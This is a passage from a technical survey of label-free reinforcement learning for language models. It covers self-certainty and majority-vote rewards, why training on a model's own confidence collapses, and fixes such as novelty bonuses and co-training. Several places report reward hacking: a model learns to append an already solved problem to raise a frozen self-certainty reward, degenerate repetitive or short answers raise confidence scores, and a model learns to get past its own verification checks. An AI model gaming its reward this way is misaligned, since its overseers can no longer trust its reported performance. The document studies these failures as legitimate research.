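| Prediction reward added | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward added, groups with no success left out | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward added, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
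| Task reward only, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |
| Reward for progress in prediction accuracy added | 32.1% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the agent still did at least as well without the prediction reward. Removing the division after the collapse left success at zero. Rewarding progress in accuracy, which is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, avoided the collapse but seems to have slowed learning. Each row except the first is a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The collapse is well established, because it happened in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the division without any safeguard, including runs in the simulated store WebShop.

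RLP also compares attempts within a group, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and its thoughts can't change the next word to make it easier to predict. If the factory's model chose which reports to read or decided what to write in them, there would be a real danger that it would favor text that is easy to predict.

Wang also tried using the predictions as training text instead of a reward. The model learned to write the correct description of the next observation through an ordinary prediction loss, and average success rose to 59.5% over three runs. But success was higher when the descriptions were shuffled between situations (81.4% and 67.9% in two runs) or replaced with random words (87.1% in one run). The correct content therefore had no measurable benefit, and the improvement is not good evidence that learning to predict the world makes an agent more capable. With 8 billion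 parameters, the correct content may even have been harmful, as two of three runs with correct descriptions fell to zero while the third reached 85.0%. If the factory adds a prediction task and its model improves, it should repeat the training with shuffled targets before attributing the improvement to the predictions.

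## Rewarding confidence and agreement in the model's own answers

Suppose the engineer's questions start arriving in the stream along with the reports, but without answers. TLM learned from such questions by predicting their wording. A more common approach is to have the model answer each question several times and reward the answers it is most confident in, or the ones it gives most often.

### Four rewards on one set of answers

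Let T be the number of tokens in an answer y, V the vocabulary size, and pₜ(v) the probability the model gives to token v at position t.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) |
| Sequence log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V pₜ(v)) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0 |

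Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's predicted distribution. Dividing the log-probability by T keeps answers from scoring worse just because they are long. Majority vote needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, such as a number or the name of a pump, while the other three rewards work on any text.

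Suppose the question is "Which pump failed on Monday?", and the model replies with a reason and a pump, one token each. Its whole vocabulary is "leak", "noise", "four" and "seven", with these invented probabilities:

| | leak | noise | four | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After "leak" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| After "noise" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

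The model answers five times, and the rewards are:

| Answer | Times given | Negative entropy | Log-probability | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leak, four | 3 | −0.78 | −0.34 | 0.72 | 1 |
| noise, four | 1 | −0.97 | −1.20 | 0.54 | 1 |
| noise, seven | 1 | −0.97 | −0.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

Every reward ranks "leak, four" first or tied for first, but they rank the other two answers differently. Log-probability ranks "noise, seven" higher, while majority vote ranks "noise, four" higher. Entropy and self-certainty give both the same score because they depend on how the probability is spread at each position, not on which token the model picked.

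Self-certainty also gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including those the model would almost never write. If the probabilities for the first token changed to 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty at that position would rise from 0.54 to 1.29, even though the model would be no surer of "leak". Still, the three confidence rewards mostly change the model in similar ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for a simplified model, training on any of the three lowers the entropy of the model's output.

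### When the favourite answer is wrong

All four rewards assume that confidence or agreement correlates with correctness. This is often true, because a model that can solve a problem tends to reach the same answer by several routes, while its mistakes lead to different answers. The assumption fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gives the correct answer.

Suppose the factory writes dates with the day first, so 03/04 means 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March. When asked ten times which month the crew replaced a seal, it answers "March" nine times and "April" once. Majority voting gives each of the nine wrong answers a reward of 1 and the right one a reward of 0. GRPO then subtracts the average reward of 0.9 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.3, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.33 and the right one gets −3. The update makes the model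 less likely to answer "April", and in the next vote all ten answers may be "March".

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking the votes with an external tool. Sampling more answers would only confirm the misreading. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it passes a strict test of consensus, which should help when the majority is weak but not when nine out of ten answers share the same mistake. Confidence rewards would not correct the misreading either if the model has no doubt about how to read the date.

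### Training on self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, without the solutions, sampling seven answers per problem. For comparison, they trained models with rewards based on correct answers and on majority votes. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

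| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor achieved only about three-quarters of the gain from labelled training on each mathematics benchmark, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as matching labelled training. Majority vote came closer. The programming scores are more surprising, since the training included no programming problems. Zhao and colleagues think that rewarding every token, rather than only the final answer, encourages the model to explain its reasoning before writing code.

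The model that computes the reward has to be updated along with the model being trained. When Zhao and colleagues computed the reward with a frozen copy of the model, the model in training learned to append an already solved problem to its answer after about 100 updates. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed.

### Training on majority votes

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the test questions without the answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, the most frequent one becomes the label, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. The scores below are averages over single answers, before and after training separately on each benchmark. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

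| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% to 15.8% | 32.7% to 73.0% | 24.9% to 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% to 46.7% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same questions with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so it had not merely memorised its own votes. After training, its single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes over 64 answers, which it could not have achieved by copying those votes.

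Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to what they call lucky hits, in which a wrong answer correctly gets a 0 because it differs from a majority answer that is also wrong. On AIME, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because only about 13% of the model's answers were right, so giving every answer a 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Also, whenever the majority answer is wrong, all the answers that get a 1 are wrong.

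### What the starting model needs

Much of the early improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with confidence rewards and sorted its MATH-500 answers by correctness and format.

| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

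(The last row comes from the published table, whose figures do not add up. Either way, the number of right answers fell between steps 20 and 40.)

A scoring program that requires the right format would show a gain of 28 problems after 20 steps, although the model solved two fewer than before. The same effect may be present in TTRL's results. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller share than it solved of the medium ones. Its accuracy on the easiest problems rose to 71.2% as its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so its earlier answers had probably often exceeded the length limit.

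If confidence rewards mainly teach a model to commit to an answer, they should do little for a model that already commits. Zhang and colleagues tested this by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or below hardly did. Entropy may not be the cause, since mixtures with more of the instruction-trained model also start out better at following the format. They did not test majority-vote rewards, and the finding may not extend to them. TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority vote, raised the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a model already trained for reasoning, from 51.7% to 69.2%.

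A model can also be too weak to benefit from these rewards. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same settings and tested them on MATH-500.

| Reward | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4% | 3.8% | 54.2% | 58.2% |
| Correct answers | 33.8% | 57.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% |
| Self-certainty | 20.8% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
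| Majority vote | 0.0% | 53.6% | 63.8% | 73.6% |

The smallest model often produced no right answer among its attempts, so the vote could not select one. But a model with a low starting score can still improve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% here but 55% on GSM8K, so it could evidently reason and was failing here for some other reason. Roy and colleagues only partly reproduced Intuitor's advantage in programming. All three rewards gave nearly the same LiveCodeBench score with a 3-billion-parameter model, but with a 7-billion-parameter model, self-certainty scored 12.5% and rewarding correct answers scored 9.9%.

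To help weak models, they start with easy problems, add synthetic ones, and skip any problem on which no two answers agree. This raised the smallest model to 32.8%, close to the result of training with labels. The factory could similarly begin with questions its model can answer from a single report.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that training on votes can correct a model's most common answer to a question, even though the vote can only return that answer, because the model learns from many questions at once. Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and applies the sum to weights that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself,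 but many wrong votes can do harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues write the majority-vote update as

G_vote = (1 − β)G_true + E,

where G_true is the update from correct answers and E is the part at right angles to it. β only changes the size of the useful step, while E pushes the model off course. If R is the length of E divided by that of G_true, then

R² = ε(s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

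Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share of those questions with a wrong vote, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients. ρ_e measures how closely the errors from different questions align, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, and ρ_g does the same for the correct gradients.

The table gives R for ε = 0.3, s_e = s_g and ρ_g = 0.02.

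| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel as the batch grows, but shared errors add up just as the correct gradients do, so increasing the batch size can't remove them.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated both updates from the same answers for five models at the start of training. After they corrected for chance variation between batches, the cosine between the two updates was 1 to within measurement error for every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues then compared several rewards on one model, including rewards based on correct labels that they had deliberately corrupted.

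| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, 30% flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | not defined | 0.90 |

The rewards in the second and third rows favour short wrong answers and penalise long right ones, making the same mistake on every question. This is strong evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. It may also explain why self-certainty, which favours a confident style on every question, does slightly worse than majority vote.

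The comparison leaves out questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because correct labels produce no update there. This omission matters because majority vote still rewards the most common mistake when every answer is wrong. Such questions could dominate the update for a very weak model, which may be why majority vote ruined the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

Two updates that agree at each step can also produce different models over a whole run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with either majority vote or correct labels as the reward, then tested it on MATH-500, which was almost entirely absent from the training data. Majority vote raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from correct labels. But it raised the accuracy of the vote over 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from correct labels.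 Still, of the 66 hardest-level problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer afterwards, about three times as many as chance would explain.

The factory's questions poorly fit the conditions under which errors cancel. If the model misreads the date format, it makes the same mistake on every question about dates, and the errors add up. Wilson and colleagues also expect problems when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, as it would if the engineer asked about pump seven every week. They advise using fresh, varied questions and taking the votes from the current model rather than an old copy.

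### Improving the signal

Several newer methods still base rewards on the model's own answers but are more selective about which ones to trust. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that a few very confident passages can make up for many doubtful ones in an average. Their method, SIF, sorts the self-certainty scores of an answer's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them within ten windows. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of its competitors. SIF ignores answers under 550 tokens and skips questions on which every answer gets the same reward.

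The table shows average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | No training | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Lu and colleagues used labelled validation problems to pick the best checkpoint from each competing run, but scored SIF at the end of training. A user without labels could not pick the best checkpoint, so SIF's practical advantage over Intuitor is probably larger than the table shows. Surprisingly, SIF beat training on correct answers for both Qwen models. The labelled runs may have had poor settings, or SIF may help in a way that has little to do with identifying right answers, since the answers its filter kept were only 2 to 5 points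 more accurate than the full set. The selection still matters, because discarding the same number of answers at random in a separate test gave a final accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 72.7% for SIF.

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement with confidence. Its agreement reward is the share of answers that match, rather than 1 or 0. The method scales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group, so that the one with the larger range doesn't dominate, and then averages the two. A high value on one reward can make up for a low value on the other. In the pump example, "leak, four" gets 0.66, "noise, four" gets −0.36 and "noise, seven" gets −1.61. "Noise, four" loses more for its low confidence than it gains for agreeing with the majority. A further penalty limits how much training changes the 2% of tokens that contribute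 most to the loss of variety.

After 160 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the combined rewards scored 68.3% on GSM8K, compared with 22.4% for Intuitor and 74.9% for training that rewarded correct answers. This comparison favors the combined method because Intuitor had peaked around steps 40 to 60 and was already failing. Agreement alone reached 75.0% at step 60 before collapsing. Combining the rewards therefore made the gains last longer but did not make them larger. At step 340, the combined method with the penalty still had 89% of its best GSM8K score. Each result comes from a single run.

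Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, take almost the opposite approach to unusual answers. In their method, EVOL-RL, the majority vote decides whether an answer's reward is high or low, and a novelty score u between 0 and 1 adjusts it within that range:

r = 0.5 + 0.5u for a majority answer, and r = −1 + 0.5u for a minority answer.

An answer's novelty is high when its reasoning differs from that of the other answers. In the pump example, "noise, four" would get 1.0 and the three identical answers 0.5 each, although the combined reward gave "noise, four" a negative score. EVOL-RL also encourages higher entropy and lets each update raise the probability of rare, well-rewarded answers more than usual.

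Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training problems without labels. They measured the accuracy of single answers and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024, single answer | AIME 2024, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, single answer | AIME 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 12.1% | 23.2% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
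| EVOL-RL | 20.7% | 47.6% | 17.5% | 39.9% |

Rewarding plain majority vote slightly improved accuracy on a single attempt, but the model solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts. The loss was greatest when the model trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems themselves. It then scored 16.7% on them with either one attempt or sixteen, so extra attempts did not help. This fits the warning about returning to the same questions.

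Variety matters because a later vote can correct a mistake only if the model still sometimes gives the right answer. In a run on the MATH-500 problems, Zhou and colleagues counted how many of the questions with a wrong majority had at least one right answer among the rest. Between steps 40 and 105, that share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with plain majority vote and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Removing the novelty score from EVOL-RL in this setting cut its result for 16 attempts on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, about the same as plain majority vote. The three additions together also improved training on correct answers by 12.7 points on the same measure, so they seem to help a model explore with both reliable and unreliable labels.

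## How optimising confidence and agreement leads to collapse

The loss of variety under majority voting follows from the reward itself, as He and colleagues show in a few steps.

### Sharpening

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, so that β sets the price of moving away from it. For a fixed reward r, the best new probability of an answer y is proportional to

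p(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

The majority answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. A full update (one that reaches this optimum) therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and shrinks the probabilities of all other answers by a common factor.

In the invented example below, the model's most probable answer to "Which pump failed on Monday?" is wrong. With β = 1, each full update multiplies that answer's odds by 2.72.

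| | Pump four (wrong) | Pump seven (right) | Other pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After one update | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After three | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

This is called sharpening, because it concentrates probability on the answer that was already most probable. If pump seven had started at 0.40, the same arithmetic would have raised its probability to 0.93, and the model would have appeared to learn.

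The updates compound because each one measures distance from the latest model. A penalty for moving away from the original model would apply the factor only once, so pump four would stop at 0.64. But β is tiny in practice. He et al. found that such a penalty with β = 0.005, which makes the factor e^200, delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

They prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability. The proof in their appendix also requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Otherwise the steps could shrink so fast that the probability converges to a value below 1.

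By the theorem, each full update near the end multiplies the distance from 1 by about e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. The earlier updates in the table multiply it by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. If each update covers only a fraction η of the way, the factor near the end is 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), as shown in the appendix. With η = 0.1 and β = 1, this is 0.94, so halving the remaining distance takes about 11 updates. Because real training makes partial updates, the theorem is a better guide to where training ends than to how fast it gets there.

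He et al. checked the result on four mathematics problems, training on each separately with 1,024 sampled answers per step. On each problem, the answer that started with the most votes kept its lead throughout, growing from between 7% and 15% of the votes to more than 98% after 50 steps. Ordinary training samples far fewer answers, often eight, so chance can decide which of two similarly likely answers wins. For example, a right answer with probability 0.35 would often beat a wrong one with probability 0.40.

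The proof covers only majority voting. He et al. sketch a similar argument for rewards that rise with an answer's probability, but it doesn't cover self-certainty, because a more probable answer doesn't necessarily have higher self-certainty.

### Early gains and later decline

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority voting at first matched or beat correct answers as a training signal on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy then fell while agreement with the vote kept rising.

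The experiments varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per vote, the number of updates per batch and the KL penalty for five rewards. The paper describes the decline as universal, but its appendix includes several settings in which self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved the model much. Nearly all the other runs eventually declined, and combining the most stable settings only postponed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

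Training collapsed sooner when more answers were sampled per vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, which also speeds up the sharpening. Reusing old votes was even more harmful. When He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems once and made 1,024 updates from them, agreement reached 100% and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

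The way a model fails depends on the reward:

- **Probability of the whole answer:** Answers become very short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003.
- **Average log-probability or negative entropy:** Answers fill up with repetition. If 100 tokens average −0.5 nats each, adding 100 repeated tokens at −0.01 improves the average to about −0.26.
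- **Majority vote or self-certainty:** Accuracy declines more slowly, and neither reward caused a collapse within one pass in the main comparison.

He et al. also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. They compared the answers the model gave before and after training when it always picked the most probable next token. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the answer was right, but made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward had usually been right already, so training still strengthened an existing preference.

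Sharpening on one problem can nevertheless help with another. After training on six problems whose best-rewarded answers were mostly wrong, the model began to answer two other problems correctly. However, these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct.

### How long a model lasts

Some models collapse much sooner than others, and He et al. use this difference to estimate which models are worth training with correct answers. Their measure, Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which less than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards a correct answer key would give. A model reaches this point by giving the same wrong answer nearly every time.

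Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more on AIME 2024 from training on correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring the collapse time of all seven took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them fully. But three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between these two groups.

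Calculating Model Collapse Step requires correct answers, although He et al. say it doesn't, because the formula compares each reward with the correct reward. Someone with an answer key could use the measure to choose a model, but the factory couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

### Why more problems can make training less stable

He et al. found that training on more problems made the result less reliable, contrary to what one would normally expect. They trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on the smaller sets with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

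Training on even 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved the model's scores on two benchmarks. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057 nats with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact explanation. Each of N problems has two possible answers, say yes and no, and the log-odds of "yes" for problem i are

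zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem with strength λ. For example, v could represent a general tendency to answer yes. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, but every problem updates v. If half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, their updates to v cancel. The outcome then depends on whether a small imbalance grows.

With three answers per vote, the average push on a problem is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the model's probability of answering "yes". The table shows the effect of shifting every problem's log-odds by 0.1 towards "yes".

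| | Push on problems leaning to yes | Push on problems leaning to no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (z = ±0.5), before the shift | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0 |
| Undecided, after the shift | 0.067 | −0.047 | 0.010 |
| Confident (z = ±2), after the shift | 0.076 | −0.084 | −0.004 |

Undecided problems amplify the shift and confident ones reduce it. The boundary lies where the favourite answer has a probability of 0.79.

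This creates a race. Each problem becomes confident at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the common shift grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore give the shift more time to grow. All the answers end up the same if N exceeds about

ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance from random sampling, F₀ is the initial push on a problem and F* is the push at the boundary, 0.096. In Ding's simulations, the numerator was effectively about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and problems starting at z = ±0.5, the critical number is about 2.6/(0.01 × 0.51), or 510. Its closeness to the 512 problems in the language-model experiment is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model.

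The simulations fit the theory well. As λ varied, the critical number ranged from 60 to 5,750 and was roughly proportional to 1/λ². Making the batches 16 times larger raised the critical number by a factor of only 2.2. Problems with high initial confidence never collapsed.

Ding also trained small transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three, briefly with correct answers and then with majority votes alone. Collapse was more common when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. Ding then built a version whose log-odds reverse sign when the two halves of the input swap, which cancels any general preference for one answer. This version never collapsed until Ding added a shared preference back. This is strong evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

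It is harder to predict whether a given network will collapse. Forecasts based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with almost no undecided problems should have been safe, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

The theory also seems inconsistent with He and colleagues' results on the number of votes. In Ding's model, using more votes slightly raises the critical number of problems, whereas He and colleagues found that it made collapse happen earlier. These are different measurements, one in problems and the other in steps, but the theory gives no reason to expect more votes to be dangerous.

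An obvious way to stop a model from always giving the same answer is to reward it for answering "yes" and "no" equally often across a batch. This kept Ding's transformers from doing so, but their accuracy still fell to chance. They learned some other rule that produced balanced answers and was unrelated to the sums. Checking only whether a model always gives the same answer would miss this failure.

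A stream adds a further difficulty because, at 32 new questions a day, the total passes 512 in under three weeks. Resetting the model to its original weights before each day's training might preserve the safety of small sets, but the model would lose what it had learned from earlier questions.

### When exploration prevents collapse

Another approach is to keep each question's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang call any reward or loss term that does this exploration, and calculate how strong it must be for a single question. Their simplest case rewards an answer by its own probability and adds a pull of strength c towards giving all n possible answers equal probability. There are three regimes:

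- If c is below 1/n, the model commits to one answer.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- Between these values, the result depends on where it starts.

With n = 10 possible answers, the boundaries are c = 0.10 and c = 0.28. Between them, a model whose leading answer has probability M, with the rest spread evenly, stays uncommitted if c exceeds (n/(n − 1))M(1 − M). This threshold is 0.18 for M = 0.2 and 0.27 for M = 0.4, so preventing collapse takes less exploration early on. For majority votes among 16 sampled answers, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77 when the other answers are equally likely. An exploration strength that prevents collapse under one reward may therefore be far too weak for another.

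A bonus for rare answers is more practical, since a model that gives every answer equal probability is useless. Suppose G − 1 of G sampled answers agree and one differs. Each majority answer gets a reward of 1 for agreeing. If an answer that occurs k times also gets a bonus of −b log(k/G), the minority answer's bonus is larger by b log(G − 1). The minority answer therefore gets a higher total reward if b exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

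When the program adds the bonus also matters. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 for seven ones and a zero. If the program adds the bonus after this division, the reward for agreement has already tripled, and the bonus needs a coefficient of 1.55 to undo a near-collapse. If the model's answers are still varied, the bonus needs a coefficient of about 1.38.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the tracked problems. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division reduced that share of problems to 2% or less, while adding it after the division left the share at 62% to 77%.

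| | Single answer right | At least one right in 32 | Best of 32, chosen by a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved correct answers but eliminated nearly all the improvement in single answers. When a separate model chose among 32 samples, the untrained model did best. A user who has such a selection model might do better to use it directly than to train on votes.

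Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority, because it preserves the answers' order. In the pump example, such exploration could keep pump seven at 0.35 but not move it ahead of pump four. The proof applies to one question in isolation, but in a real model, training on other questions can change the order, for better or worse.

### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

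*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) makes the most direct theoretical case for self-rewarding. In its setup, each answer's reward is its own log-probability, and training runs for T rounds with n pairs of answers in each. The paper proves that a single round can fail badly if the starting model has low confidence in its answers, but that the starting model's influence fades exponentially over later rounds. It presents this decay as protection against collapse.

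However, the theorem concerns the model's confidence in its own favourite answer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the starting model's probability for its most likely answer. γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely, and c is the lowest probability of the most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The proof also assumes that training can reach the best possible update.

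None of these assumptions concerns correctness, so a model that gives the wrong pump a probability of 0.93 still satisfies the guarantee for δ = 0.1. Fu and colleagues therefore prove much the same thing as He and colleagues, but they describe the result as stability rather than as a possible cause of collapse. The result would guarantee accuracy only if we also assumed that the model's most probable answer is right.

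The claim about weak starting models is also less impressive than it looks. Since c includes the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model with very low confidence makes c small, which permanently weakens the guarantee.

### Bringing in an independent check

He et al. see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They had a model write solutions and then judge them in a separate prompt, and used its judgments as the reward. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters both became more accurate than when rewarded for average log-probability. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model learned to get past its own checks, but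 their accuracy recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

The model also had to follow the checking instructions. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one of them.

This reward is classed as external, although the same model does the checking. The reward works because the prompt contains everything needed for the check. For the factory's questions, this is true only if the prompt includes the relevant report. Without the report, checking the answer "pump four" requires the same missing fact as answering the question.

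A second model can make the reward more independent of the model being trained. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models that share no weights and rewards each for agreeing with the other's majority vote. Suppose the models initially answer a question correctly with probabilities p_A and p_B, and all wrong answers are grouped as one. If both learn at the same rate, they converge on the right answer when p_A + p_B is above 1 and on the wrong one when it is below 1. A model that rewards itself needs a probability above 0.5 to converge on the right answer.

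Yang and colleagues give an example in which two models' probabilities of the correct answer are 0.9 and 0.2 on half the questions and 0.2 and 0.9 on the other half. Each model would end up right on half the questions if trained separately, but both would be right on all of them if trained together, because the two probabilities always sum to 1.1. If the probabilities were instead 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9, joint training would lead both models to the wrong answer, even though the better one would have reached the right answer alone. Under the theorem, joint training enlarges the range of starting points from which both models go wrong by exactly as much as the range from which both succeed.

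In the experiments, the two models came from different families, and one received reworded questions. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics, programming and science benchmarks.

| Model | No training | Own majority vote | Other model's vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
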